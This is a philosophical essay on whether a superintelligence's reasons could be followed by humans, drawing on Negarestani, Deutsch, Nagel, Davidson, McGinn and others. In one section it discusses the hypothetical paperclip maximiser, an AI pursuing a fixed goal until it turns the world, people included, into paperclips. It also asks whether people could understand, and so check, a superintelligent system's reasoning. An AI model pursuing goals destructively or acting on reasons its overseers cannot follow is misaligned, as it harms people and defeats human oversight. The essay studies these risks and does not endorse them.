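Moynihan also suggests why people find the idea of an unfathomable superintelligence so attractive. Thomas Love Peacock's satirical novel *Melincourt* (1817) includes a philosopher called Mr Mystic, who lives on an "Island of Pure Intelligence" hidden by fog and finds his way about with a torch that gives off darkness. Peacock was mocking the fashion for Kant, but Moynihan points out that Kant also disliked obscurity, and quotes his complaint that mystics follow the motto "Make it dark!" to seem profound.

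Moynihan sees modern versions of Mr Mystic in Land and other writers for whom a coming superintelligence is so far beyond human standards that nobody can say anything about it, and so nobody has to get anything right. He finds "nothing so unimaginative as Lovecraftian horror apropos its unimaginability" (H. P. Lovecraft wrote horror stories about beings too alien for the human mind to bear). Every generation can make some future thing sound deep by calling it indescribable, which is easy to do because no description could ever contradict the claim.

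This is a fair warning about the tone of some writing on superintelligence, but it is a weak argument against opacity. Moynihan himself insists, quoting the philosopher Richard Rorty, that the causes of a belief don't tell us whether it is justified. Someone could believe in an unfathomable superintelligence because they enjoy the thrill, and still be right. The diagnosis also doesn't fit everyone. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies, and Vinge's principle is a short argument in plain words that anyone can check.

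In Gironi's interview *Engineering the World, Crafting the Mind*, Negarestani said that philosophy's first priority is "semantic transparency", which means that readers should be able to tell what a writer is claiming. He praised dry, exact authors over Land, whom he considers a great stylist and a poor thinker. That standard is hard to square with his own *Intelligence and Spirit*, which is notoriously difficult to read, or with Moynihan's review, which contains words like "metagrobolizing". Still, both texts are full of arguments that a patient reader can extract. So a text can consist entirely of reasons and still be too hard for most people who try to read it.

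### Would a paperclip maximiser change its mind?

Moynihan uses the same argument to conclude that a well-known fear is probably overwrought, the fear of a machine that pursues a goal such as making paperclips until it has turned the whole world, including people, into paperclips. The fear depends on what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the orthogonality thesis: with some caveats, an artificial mind could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. Negarestani rejects this thesis. He writes that a machine with the full range of human conceptual abilities "can have neither indelible norms nor fixed goals", even if its makers wired it to maximise paperclips. It could question whether paperclips were worth making.

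But an agent can question a goal without being moved to give it up. Many people understand the arguments against eating meat, and can even restate them well, but still eat it. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis, namely that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible. One example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a goal-seeking agent that would need infinite computing power, but Armstrong argues that physical agents of this sort could also exist.

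Much of this dispute is again about the word "intelligence". Moynihan notes that Bostrom uses it to mean skill at reaching goals, whereas Negarestani also includes judging those goals. Both could be right about intelligence as they define it, but the danger would remain, because a machine that was only skilled at reaching goals could still destroy the world. *Intelligence and Spirit* doesn't help much with this danger. According to *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit*, an overview by a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, the book doesn't engage with arguments about how to align AI with human aims.

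Land rejects Bostrom's thesis too, but for a different reason. As Le explains it, achieving any goal requires intelligence, so a machine that reflected on its goals would realise that it really wanted more intelligence. This doesn't follow, because money is also useful for almost any purpose, yet most people who reflect on this do not conclude that money was their purpose all along.

A paperclip maximiser would be a terrible thing to build, but it would be easy to understand in one respect. Anyone who knew its goal could foresee the outcome, even if its methods were baffling, just as Yudkowsky could foresee arriving at the airport. If it opened a mine, it would be because it needed steel for paperclips. A machine that revised its goals whenever it found better reasons would lack this advantage, because people would have to understand the reasons for each revision just to know what the machine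 was trying to achieve. So Negarestani's objection to the maximiser, if it succeeds, makes it more important that people can follow a superintelligence's reasons, but no more likely that they can.

### Could a language be impossible to translate?

In *Posthuman Life* (2014), the philosopher David Roden doubts that anyone can say in advance what limits non-human minds would have. He counts something as posthuman if it descends from people or their technology but has become independent of human society and acts for purposes that humans did not set. Because nobody has met such a being, Roden argues, nobody is entitled to assume that it would share the structure of human thought, with its public language and exchange of reasons. He concludes only that philosophical argument alone can't rule out posthumans whose minds are alien to us.

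Moynihan accepts that there are probably far more possible kinds of intelligence than the human kind. But he replies that anyone who talks about them is already using the distinction between right and wrong judgements, and that this limits which minds we can intelligibly suppose to exist. It does limit what people can say, but it may not limit which minds could exist. Roden could reply that people may be unable to describe some of the things that could come to exist.

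The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument for closing that gap. His essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) considers whether two peoples, or scientists of two periods, might think so differently that neither could understand the other. Davidson proposed that having a way of thinking goes together with having a language, so a completely alien way of thinking would come with a language that nobody could translate into ours. But if no interpreter can match any of a creature's noises with anything it might mean, this is just as much evidence that the creature isn't speaking as that its language is untranslatable.

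Davidson thought we don't understand what it would mean for a creature to speak and say true things that no one could translate. We explain what makes a French sentence true by saying something like "'La neige est blanche' is true if and only if snow is white." The second half translates the French sentence. Without a translation, we can't say what would make the sentence true.

Davidson also considered languages that we could translate in part. He argued that interpreters can't identify a difference in concepts unless they assume agreement about nearly everything else. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl" (both are boats with two masts, but the smaller mast stands further back on a yawl). He may have mistaken where the mast is, or he may use the word differently from you. You can wonder which only because you assume that he sees the boat and its masts and is talking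 about what is in front of him.

Applied to AI, this argument is partly reassuring. If people had grounds for saying that a superintelligence was reasoning, and not just getting results, they would already have understood a good deal of what it said. If its reasons were completely opaque, people could not tell whether it had any. But the argument concerns what people could recognise as thought. It limits what thought could exist only if all thought must be recognisable to people, a premise that the American philosopher Thomas Nagel rejected.

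In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel considers people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They can talk, and they know a great deal about the world, but they will never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. He then imagines a whole species like this, with no one cleverer around. One of them, whom he calls Realist junior, wonders whether there are things about the world that none of them could ever grasp. We can see that there are, but Davidson's argument seems to imply that Realist junior is talking nonsense, since he can't give an example and no one he knows could translate one for him. Nagel adds that beings who stood to us as we stand to the nine-year-olds could say that there are things we can't grasp, and that this would be true even if no such beings existed.

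The nine-year-olds are a harder case for Negarestani than Vinge's goldfish. A goldfish has never made a claim or heard an objection, so Negarestani can say it falls outside the comparison. The nine-year-olds can be wrong and know it, and they argue with one another. Their language translates into part of ours, so they would easily recognise an adult physicist as a speaker. They could follow her when she talked about breakfast or the weather, and they might notice exactly when in her lecture they stopped understanding.

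Nagel stipulates that the people in his example can't grow up, whereas real nine-year-olds do, and some become physicists. Whether adult humans also have a limit on what they can understand is disputed. The physicist David Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any mind could understand. But Nagel's example shows that this claim needs its own argument, because being able to give and recognise reasons doesn't guarantee being able to follow all of them.

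### Intelligible to whom?

Ten thousand copies of a superintelligent system could work on physics together, inventing notation as they need it, challenging one another's claims and withdrawing the ones that fail. Each copy could give reasons for its beliefs that the others could follow. This community of reasoners would meet every condition in Negarestani's argument, but a human physicist who joined the discussion might understand as little as a nine-year-old would at a seminar on relativity.

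The main gap in the argument is that none of its five steps mentions people. Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that a general intelligence has reasons that *somebody* could follow. To show that a superintelligence would be fathomable, it would have to show that *people* could follow them.

Negarestani's own views give further reason to doubt that humans would understand a superintelligent system. He expects artificial languages to surpass natural ones in both grammar and meaning, and he has written that reason has a programme of revision "over which human has no hold". Urbanomic, the book's publisher, describes intelligence in its summary as the "impersonal and collective evolution of a thought". If intelligence belongs to a collective, what matters is whether the collective can follow its own reasons, and its human members might contribute less and less to it over time.

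One of his side's answers is that a superintelligence would have human origins. Kanzi grows up among adult speakers and learns their standards before it can improve on them, and Negarestani takes the idea of a childlike machine from the computer scientist Alan Turing. Moynihan concludes that any later minds would have to remember us as their past. Present language models fit this picture to some extent, because they start from human writing. If a system then moved away from human ideas through a series of revisions, each with a reason that made sense at the stage before, a person could in principle start from those human ideas and learn the revisions in order.

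Negarestani points out that Einstein's theory of gravitation had to include Newton's as a special case. A physicist who knew only Newton's theory could confirm that Einstein's equations give nearly the same answers when gravity is weak and things move slowly, then find where the answers start to differ and ask why. This suggests that people would at least know where to begin with a superintelligence's physics, because it too would have to agree with ours wherever ours works.

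Davidson saw a difficulty with long chains of translation. Suppose that English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian can't be translated into English. Many small differences between languages might add up to one too large for any translator. Davidson answered that we then couldn't tell whether the Saturnian was translating or doing something we had misunderstood. That answer may protect his theory, but it does little to reassure anyone who relies on one AI system to explain what another means.

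The system might also revise its ideas far faster than people could learn them. People would then lack the time to understand it, as they did with a plan built on thousands of new discoveries.

The chain might also be incomplete. Negarestani and Moynihan insist on the difference between reasons and causes, and training changes a neural network through causes. A program adjusts the weights to reduce an error, and nobody, including the network, needs to have an argument for the resulting concepts. The network might be able to defend its new concepts afterwards, but people would have no history of reasons to retrace.

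Another answer is that reasoning needs opposition. *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude*, an essay in French, quotes a 2025 text in which Negarestani defines rationality as practices that force revision to meet resistance. A superintelligence that answered to no one would therefore risk going wrong without noticing. This gives it a reason to want critics, but they need not be human. Its copies could argue with it, and a failed experiment would show it that it was wrong even if no human could follow its reasoning.

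Negarestani could also say that "we" are not a species. He cares about the community of those who give and take reasons, and he expects humans to remake themselves over time. Vinge similarly allowed that people who had amplified their own intelligence would understand the world after the singularity. This may well be true, but it doesn't tell us whether humans as they are now could understand a superintelligent system.

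Perhaps the best reply is to read the "must" in "an intelligent system must be intelligible" as a demand. Moynihan stresses that a rule keeps its authority when people break it, so a system that didn't explain itself to humans would not refute him. On this reading, a system that can give people reasons owes them reasons, at least when it affects their lives. Similarly, judges in many courts must give reasons for their decisions. A judge who gives none has failed at part of the job, but the prisoner still goes to jail unless a higher court steps in. The people who build and use AI systems would likewise have to enforce the demand, for instance by refusing to act on conclusions that come without reasons they can follow.

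## Can people understand anything that can be explained?

David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks adult humans have no limit like the one Nagel imagined for his nine-year-olds. He argues this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and he intends the argument to cover artificial minds as well.

### Universal explainers

Deutsch was replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch thinks this could mean two things. If our brains merely lack speed or memory, we can make up the difference with tools, as people have long done with pencil and paper. If they lack something that no tool could supply, we could never explain part of the world, and Deutsch considers this no better than believing in the supernatural. He writes that anyone who accepts a realm that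 only superhumans can explain might as well have kept the myth of Persephone, in which winter comes because a goddess has gone to the underworld.

Deutsch concludes that people are universal explainers, minds that can create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can think about anything a person can, would also be one. In the book, he calls this a guess. He says that human creativity and the attributes associated with it seem to have arrived in a single jump, and that he knows of no plausible argument that they belong to different levels. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he writes more bluntly that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory that technology can remove.

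The comparison with Persephone is unfair to Rees. The myth competes with a real explanation of winter, but Rees's suggestion is about what people can understand, so it doesn't compete with any explanation. The world could be fully explainable and still contain things that humans can't grasp, just as relativity can be explained, but not to Nagel's nine-year-olds.

Deutsch gives a better argument in a podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *David Deutsch*. He says that anyone who declares something impossible must explain why, because otherwise they could say the same about anything. Mathematicians can meet this demand with proofs that some propositions are undecidable. Even then, they can understand a good deal about the functions involved without being able to calculate their values. The philosopher Colin McGinn has tried to meet the demand for human minds by arguing that they have innate limits.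 Deutsch's demand is a sensible rule for researchers, who shouldn't abandon a problem merely because it might be beyond them. But it doesn't show that nothing is beyond them, and Deutsch grants that no experiment could prove his view wrong.

### One machine for every program

Deutsch thinks the hardware of minds can differ only in speed and memory. He bases this on computational universality, the principle that a single machine can run any program, given enough time and storage. Alan Turing described such a machine in 1936.

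The machine can be as simple as a few counters and three instructions: add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter, and jump to another line of the program if a counter is at zero. To add 3 and 4, it moves units from the first counter to the second until the first is empty. To multiply, it adds repeatedly. A program is a list of symbols, so a programmer can encode it as a number and put that number in a counter. One machine can therefore hold a description of another and work out, step by step, what the other would do. With enough time and counters that can grow without limit, a machine with those three instructions can compute anything a supercomputer can.

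Some simpler machines can't compute everything a universal computer can. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and nowhere to write things down can't check whether the brackets in every formula match, because somebody can always nest them more deeply than it can count. It could if it had unlimited space to write. But nobody has found a machine that can compute more than a universal computer. A quantum computer is much faster at some tasks, but it computes the same functions as an ordinary one. In the blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives this "ceiling to computational expressive power" as his reason for doubting that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs.

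People can follow simple instructions with pencil and paper, so their brains are universal too, given enough paper. Deutsch uses this to answer the suggestion that aliens or AIs might have a special organ for concepts that we lack. He told Patel that such an organ could only be another computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals. Engineers could in principle build a device that computed the same signals and attach it to a human brain.

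So far this argument is only about hardware. Deutsch guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made enough intricate changes to its neurons, yet apes don't understand quantum theory. On his account, they lack the right program, so he needs a separate argument that the human program can reach every explanation.

A reader who commented on *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) used two chess programs to show how much the program matters. On the same computers, Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger than Chessmaster, enough to score roughly ten points in every eleven games.

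### A very large notebook

Greg Egan, the science-fiction writer in that interview, holds a view close to Deutsch's. He believes humans have crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any being capable of abstract reasoning. His 1988 Amiga could do any calculation that his 2008 iMac could, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. Similarly, he thinks if we met aliens from a billion-year-old civilisation, we could understand whatever they told us, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

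*Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, a LessWrong post, discusses where Egan and Yudkowsky disagree. One commenter objected that some people could learn to carry out the steps of a universal machine but could never learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. The commenter added that somebody with infinite time and paper could even train a chimp to simulate a human brain, though the chimp would be no wiser. Another commenter mentioned the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing the language.

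These commenters are right that running a program is different from understanding it. A person who spent three thousand years working out a language model's next word by hand would be in the same position as the man in the room. Deutsch should agree, because he draws a similar distinction. In *The Theory of Everything*, he imagines that an alien gives us an oracle that predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. If we described a spaceship to it, it could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but we would have to understand the ship ourselves to work out how to prevent the explosion.

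Deutsch's example of the ape raises a further difficulty. He says that installing a human mind in an ape's brain would create a person inside deficient hardware without teaching the ape anything. Likewise, installing a superintelligence's program in a human brain would create a superintelligence without teaching the original person anything. To show that people could understand a superintelligence, Deutsch therefore has to show that they could learn its ideas while remaining the same people.

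One of Egan's defenders on LessWrong argued that someone who can reliably get from one equation to the next can follow a proof of any length, even if they can keep only a few equations in mind at a time. This is only a partial answer, because a person can agree with every line of a proof and still have no idea why the theorem is true.

A notebook stores the earlier lines, but the reader still has to see how they fit together. Another reader of Egan's interview argued that understanding requires a person to model several things at once in working memory. People can get around this limit by grouping several ideas into one. "A difference of two squares" is a single idea to anyone who has learned the algebra, though it was once several lines of work. Perhaps people can break every idea into groups small enough to hold in mind. Universality doesn't guarantee this, because a computer doesn't have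 to understand what it is computing.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion also argued from evolution. If there is only one level of general intelligence, it would be a strange coincidence that it is exactly the level at which our ancestors could build an agricultural civilisation. The commenter thought it likelier that there are higher levels and that we have reached only the first useful one. This is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because if a threshold exists, the first species to cross it would be only just past it, and farming might be one of the first things it did. The argument does show that our success as a species is poor evidence that we are at the highest level.

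### Can everyone understand everything?

Patel raised a more practical objection with Deutsch. In a survey of American adults, between 21% and 24% scored at the lowest level of literacy, and Patel said people at this level can't do things like add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. If they couldn't, not all people are universal explainers.

Deutsch replied that they could, in principle. He accepts that brain damage puts certain things out of some people's reach, but he doesn't believe this applies to a quarter of the population. He thinks most of them lack the knowledge and the reasons to acquire it. He compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to do the work. When some of Deutsch's relatives had to move to a very foreign country, they soon spoke languages they had never expected or wanted to learn.

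Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which is roughly what you would get by testing the same person on two different days. This suggests that much of the difference between people is built in. Deutsch suggested that parents might unconsciously respond to some trait the twins share, such as an aspect of their appearance, and that this treatment might then affect the twins' IQ. That is possible, but Deutsch couldn't say what the trait was, so his suggestion lacks the good explanation he requires of other people's claims.

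Even so, the twin studies don't refute him. An IQ test measures how well someone does in an hour or so, so a universal explainer who thought slowly would get a low score. To tell whether a person was slow or incapable, researchers would have to give them excellent teaching and as much time as they wanted, which might be longer than a lifetime. One LessWrong commenter saw no difference between being slow and being incapable, because "a limit is a limit". Someone else asked whether a person who couldn't afford the textbooks would also count as unable to understand quantum field theory.

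A system can be fathomable even if some people can't follow it. But the differences between people still matter to Deutsch's case, because they look like differences of degree. If understanding comes in degrees, there is no obvious reason why the best human physicist should be at the top of the scale.

### A trillion steps

Deutsch, Egan and Aaronson all make an exception for speed. To see how large this exception is, suppose a superintelligence supports a conclusion with an argument a trillion steps long, and every step is easy. A person who read one step a second without stopping would need about 32,000 years. A computer that performed a billion steps a second would need less than 17 minutes. A million people could share the reading and finish in 12 days, but each of them would have read only a millionth of the argument.

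Egan made the same exception in his comparison, saying that the Amiga could do anything the iMac could "apart from responding to external events in real time". This exception matters because people usually have to decide in real time whether to act on a machine's advice.

Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a difference only in speed can matter philosophically if it is large enough. Whether a calculation takes 10 seconds or 20 matters only to engineers. But some gaps are so vast that they amount to differences in kind, such as the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

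Computer scientists study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, *n*. If a method takes *n*² steps, a problem of size 100 takes 10,000 steps, which a person could do in three hours. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps, a problem of the same size takes about 10³⁰ steps, and a computer doing a billion steps a second would need 40 trillion years. Both problems are computable, so universality applies equally to both.

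Aaronson also points out that people decide somebody is conscious after a finite conversation, so in theory a table could list every possible conversation of that length with a sensible next reply. A machine that only looked up replies in this table could converse like a person. The table is finite, but it is far too big to fit inside the observable universe. So even if people could understand a superintelligence "given enough time and memory", the amount they would need might be impossibly large.

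Aaronson nevertheless agrees with Deutsch about the principle. In *The Singularity Is Far* he writes that we could understand history after the singularity only "by playing it in extreme slow motion". He later made this more precise, conjecturing that for every AI that could physically exist, there is some number *k* such that a reasonably intelligent human could understand the AI if it ran *k* times slower. But *k* might be something like 10²⁰, in which case humans could not understand the AI in practice. At that rate, one second of its thinking would take about three trillion years, more than two hundred times the age of the universe.

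Deutsch would answer that we can speed ourselves up with whatever technology makes the AI fast. Patel doubted that anyone could expand human brains so easily. Even if such upgrades worked, they would help only the people who had them, like Vinge's amplified humans.

The mathematics of complexity also gives some reason to hope that people could understand a superintelligence's methods. Speed alone helps little when a method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n. A computer that is a billion times faster can only handle problems about 30 units larger, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. If a superintelligence solved such a problem of size 1,000, it must have found a shortcut, and people might be able to learn it, as they can with the one for 8,051. But the shortcut might instead consist of millions of small tricks that nobody could learn.

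### Fewer and deeper theories

Whether a superintelligence's reasons would be too long for us to follow depends partly on whether knowledge gets harder for one person to grasp as it grows. In an earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch recalls hearing as a child that nobody could any longer know everything that was known, and refusing to believe it. He took knowing everything to mean understanding everything that anyone understands, rather than memorising every fact, such as the names of 600,000 species of beetle.

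He argues that knowledge gets broader as people explain new things, which gives everyone more to learn, and deeper as one general theory replaces several narrower ones. "Breadth makes it harder; depth makes it easier", he writes, and he thinks that depth is slowly outweighing breadth.

Electricity and magnetism are a good example. In the early 19th century, physicists had separate laws for electric charges, magnets and currents, and a separate theory of light. Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell brought electricity and magnetism together in one theory, in which a changing magnetic field produces an electric field and a changing electric field produces a magnetic one. The two can keep each other going and travel through empty space as a wave, at a speed of

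*c* = 1/√(ε₀μ₀).

Physicists can find the two constants, ε₀ and μ₀, using electrical equipment on a laboratory bench. Putting them into the formula for the speed of electromagnetic waves gives about 300,000 kilometres a second, the speed of light. Light is therefore an electromagnetic wave, and the laws of reflection and refraction follow from the same theory. Students now learn one theory where they would once have needed several. Its mathematics is harder than that of any of the older laws. Deutsch admits that a modern theory may be more difficult than any of the rules it replaces, but argues that there are far fewer theories to learn. He claims that a modern architect understands incomparably more than a medieval master builder did, without needing longer training.

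Physics since the 1920s suggests the opposite. It has had two fundamental theories, general relativity for gravity and quantum theory for atoms and their parts. Times Higher Education's *Theories of Everything, by Frank Close*, a book review, calls both "enormously successful", but they have not merged into one. Physics Today's *The Beginning of Infinity*, a critical review of Deutsch's later book, says the two give apparently incompatible accounts of the world. Each is deeper than what it replaced, but a physicist has to learn both, and still needs the older theories of Newton and Maxwell for most everyday problems. Deutsch concedes that much of what doctors know still consists of rules of thumb, and each new one is a further reason to specialise.

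If deeper theories do replace many narrower ones, a superintelligence's best theory of physics might be easier to learn than the collection we have now. But people who learned it wouldn't automatically understand everything the system did with it. Deutsch's example is quasars, extremely bright objects that astronomers now explain as hot matter falling into black holes. General relativity and other known theories were enough to explain them, yet it took years of research to see how. A superintelligence's plan could use only physics we already know and still need a very long explanation.

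People don't have to read a well-organised explanation in full, though. Suppose the system divides its trillion-step argument into 100 parts and describes each in a sentence, then divides each part into 100 smaller ones, and so on. The sixth level consists of single steps, because 100⁶ is a trillion. A person who doubted one step could get to it by reading 600 sentences, which would take less than an hour. They would have to trust that the other sentences were accurate, or check some of them in the same way.

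This works only if each part has a point that a sentence can express, as the parts of Maxwell's theory do. But Deep Blue's reason for preferring one move to another might be just the result of comparing 36 billion positions, and mathematicians have proved that some things have no description much shorter than themselves.

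## Do human minds have limits that no explanation can overcome?

Several philosophers disagree with Deutsch and think some ideas are permanently beyond human understanding. Their main worry is that the structure of a mind can put an idea out of reach, however short the explanation is and however long the listener studies it. If they are right, a superintelligence might have a reason that fits on one page but that no human could understand.

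### Closed minds

Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to an understanding of that theory. He argues that minds are biological products and, like bodies, differ in what they can do. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, but it will never have the concept of an electron, even though electrons exist. So there may be true theories that humans will never understand, and these theories need not involve anything supernatural.

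McGinn imagines a creature whose ideas are all copies of things it has seen, heard or felt, which is how the philosopher David Hume thought human minds worked. The creature could notice that water boils and wonder why, but it could never understand the reason because it could never form the idea of an atom. It might decide that boiling was a miracle.

McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. Some property of the brain must explain how its cells give rise to experience, but introspection shows us only the experience, and brain research shows us only the cells. He admits that a long history of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". In later work he traced the failure to the way people understand things, which is by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine. He believes nobody can understand experience as a combination of brain cells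 in this way.

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which humans could in principle solve, and mysteries, which they couldn't. In his Vatican lecture *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) called the existence of mysteries a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that enable an embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects the genes that give us our mental abilities to limit them too. Rats can't learn a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however much training they get. Whether something is a mystery depends on the species, since ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can't.

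Chomsky thinks we should be grateful for these limits. An animal whose genes didn't constrain its growth would be a shapeless blob, moulded by the accidents of its surroundings. Similarly, a mind without any built-in structure wouldn't be good at anything.

*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) describes how others have extended the argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out that natural selection is economical. Our ancestors didn't need to understand the universe at large to have children, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that every finite thinking system, evolved or not, has a structure that restricts what it can represent. If Fodor was right, a superintelligence would have blind spots too, and they might differ from ours.

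It is hard to deny that human minds have some limits. But the comparison with bodies doesn't show that these limits can't be overcome, because people have no wings and yet they fly. Chomsky grants that instruments sometimes let us match the navigation of insects. A definite structure doesn't always bring the relevant kind of limit either. The machine with a few counters and three instructions has a very definite structure, and it can run any program. Boudry and colleagues raise the possibility that humans are more like universal computers, while other animals are like adding machines, which can only add. Running a program is different from understanding it, but if this is possible, a mind's definite structure doesn't prove that it must be closed to some explanations.

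### Is gravity a mystery?

Chomsky suggests that people may never understand gravity. Galileo and his successors thought they understood a phenomenon only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that reproduced it, with parts pushing on other parts. Newton's gravity doesn't work like that, since the sun pulls on the earth across empty space. Newton called this "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it, and he spent the rest of his life looking for an explanation that avoided it.

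According to Chomsky's earlier paper *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009), scientists then lowered their aims without quite admitting it. They gave up hope of finding the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. Humans may never understand how gravity could arise from matter as Newton conceived of it.

Einstein's theory later replaced the pull across empty space with curved spacetime, which no craftsman could build either. So Chomsky has a point about what people once hoped for. But if gravity is an example of a mystery, a mystery needn't stop anyone from following the reasons for a conclusion. Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. An apple near the ground falls 4.9 metres in its first second. The moon is about 60 times as far from the earth's centre as the apple is, so in one second it should fall 4.9 metres divided by 60², or about 1.4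 millimetres, from the straight line it would otherwise follow. Astronomers can confirm that it does. A student can follow every step of this without any idea how the earth pulls on the moon. Humans could still understand a superintelligence whose reasons were mysterious only in this sense.

### Language, pencil and paper

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, Dennett (1991) accepted that some phenomena might always be beyond human understanding. But he found it embarrassing that a fellow philosopher had placed consciousness among them after so little inquiry. He pointed out that the brains we are born with can't grasp long division, let alone calculus, without pencil and paper or a blackboard. People "off-load" much of the work to things they have made, so the limits of an unaided brain are a poor guide to what a person can learn.

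Dennett considered language the greatest of these aids, and he used it to point out an apparent inconsistency in Chomsky and Fodor's views. Both had praised the brain's ability to parse, and so presumably to understand, the endless sentences of a human language. Dennett asked why people who can understand all those sentences couldn't understand the ones that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness.

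The weak word here is "presumably", because someone can parse a sentence without understanding it. A musician who went to a friend's doctoral examination in physics found it surreal, because she knew most of the words but could make no sense of the discussion. To understand it, she would have had to learn the mathematics behind it, and Dennett and McGinn disagree about whether people can learn every concept.

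Dennett's better argument is that the monkey is a poor example of closure. It can't understand the question about electrons any more than the answer, and "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People, however, do understand the question about consciousness. Dennett asked McGinn for a real creature that definitely understands some question but definitely could never understand the answer. McGinn's candidates are the imaginary creature with Hume's mind and five-year-olds trying to learn relativity, who may be able to understand it when they are older.

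This should make people more hopeful about the questions they can already ask. It offers less reassurance about a superintelligence, whose decisions might depend on something people had never thought to ask about. Nobody would feel baffled in that case, but that would not be evidence that they had understood.

Boudry and colleagues develop Dennett's point about aids into a general reply. Our eyes can't detect ultraviolet light, but instruments can translate it into something we can see. Writing stores more than anyone can remember, and mathematical models let scientists study a climate that nobody could simulate in their head. Scientists also rely on one another's knowledge. Thousands of people worked to find the particle called the Higgs boson, and the physics community collectively understands every detail of the discovery, though probably no single physicist does.

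They imagine alien anthropologists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors report that human brains evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved spacetime or quantum theory. They would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. This is a good answer to Pinker's argument from economy. (The aliens could have written the same report about chimpanzees, though, and so far they would have been right.)

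Boudry and colleagues expect that if people ever reach a limit, progress will slow gradually, with each advance taking more effort than the last, rather than stop suddenly. They also say that anyone who declares something a mystery must show that no possible combination of aids would help, including aids that nobody has invented yet. This is a fair reply to McGinn's confidence, but no one could meet that standard, and a claim that fails to meet it could still be true.

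### Cubes in four dimensions

McGinn's evidence for cognitive closure is mostly a feeling. He writes that the head spins when we think about how a brain could produce experience. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that he confuses being unable to produce a true theory of something with having the true theory but being unable to find it intuitive. The feeling he describes is evidence only of the second.

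Their later paper with Edis gives the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Probably no one can picture one, but its parts are easy to count. Sliding a square at right angles to itself makes a cube, and sliding a cube in a fourth direction makes a tesseract. The cube's 8 corners become 16, one set where the cube starts and another where it stops. Its 12 edges become 24 for the same reason, and each of the 8 corners draws a new edge as it moves, which makes 32. Someone who follows this knows why a tesseract has 32 edges, even if they can't picture one.

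Intuition can also catch up. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum, sounds like pure quantum strangeness. But no wave of any kind can be squeezed into a short stretch of space and keep a single wavelength. If Δ*x* is the spread in its position and Δ*k* the spread in its wave number (2π divided by the wavelength), then

Δ*x* Δ*k* ≥ ½.

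In quantum theory, a particle's momentum *p* is its wave number *k* multiplied by a constant, ħ. Multiplying both sides of Δ*x* Δ*k* ≥ 1/2 by ħ gives Δ*x* Δ*p* ≥ ħ/2, which is Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Boudry and colleagues report that experienced physicists collect many such comparisons and can often tell that a result is wrong before they can say why, while a beginner can only trust the calculation.

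Finding a theory intuitive is a poor sign that it is true. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, made sense to almost everyone for more than a thousand years. People who asked a superintelligence for an explanation they found intuitive might get one that was simple and satisfying but false.

But this defence of human understanding has a gap, because people can't always follow the reasons behind an accurate representation. Deutsch's oracle, for example, would accurately predict every experiment and explain nothing. Vlerick and Boudry partly guard against this by saying that understanding requires a connected web of beliefs that fit the facts. Their later paper, however, counts computers among the aids that extend what people can represent. Scientists can say why a climate model predicts what it does because they wrote its equations. If the aid were a superintelligence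 that worked out its own theories, people could "represent" everything it knew simply by owning it, and they might not understand any of it. Vlerick and Boudry also concede in a footnote that they have refuted only McGinn's argument and haven't shown that humans can understand everything.

### Chimpanzees and ants

People who expect a superintelligence to be incomprehensible often say that it will be to us as we are to chimpanzees or ants. In one online discussion of whether an AGI could explain its goals, a participant described a tower of species in which an amoeba can never comprehend a fish, a fish can't comprehend a chimpanzee, and a chimpanzee can't comprehend a human. The participant saw no reason to think that the tower ends with us.

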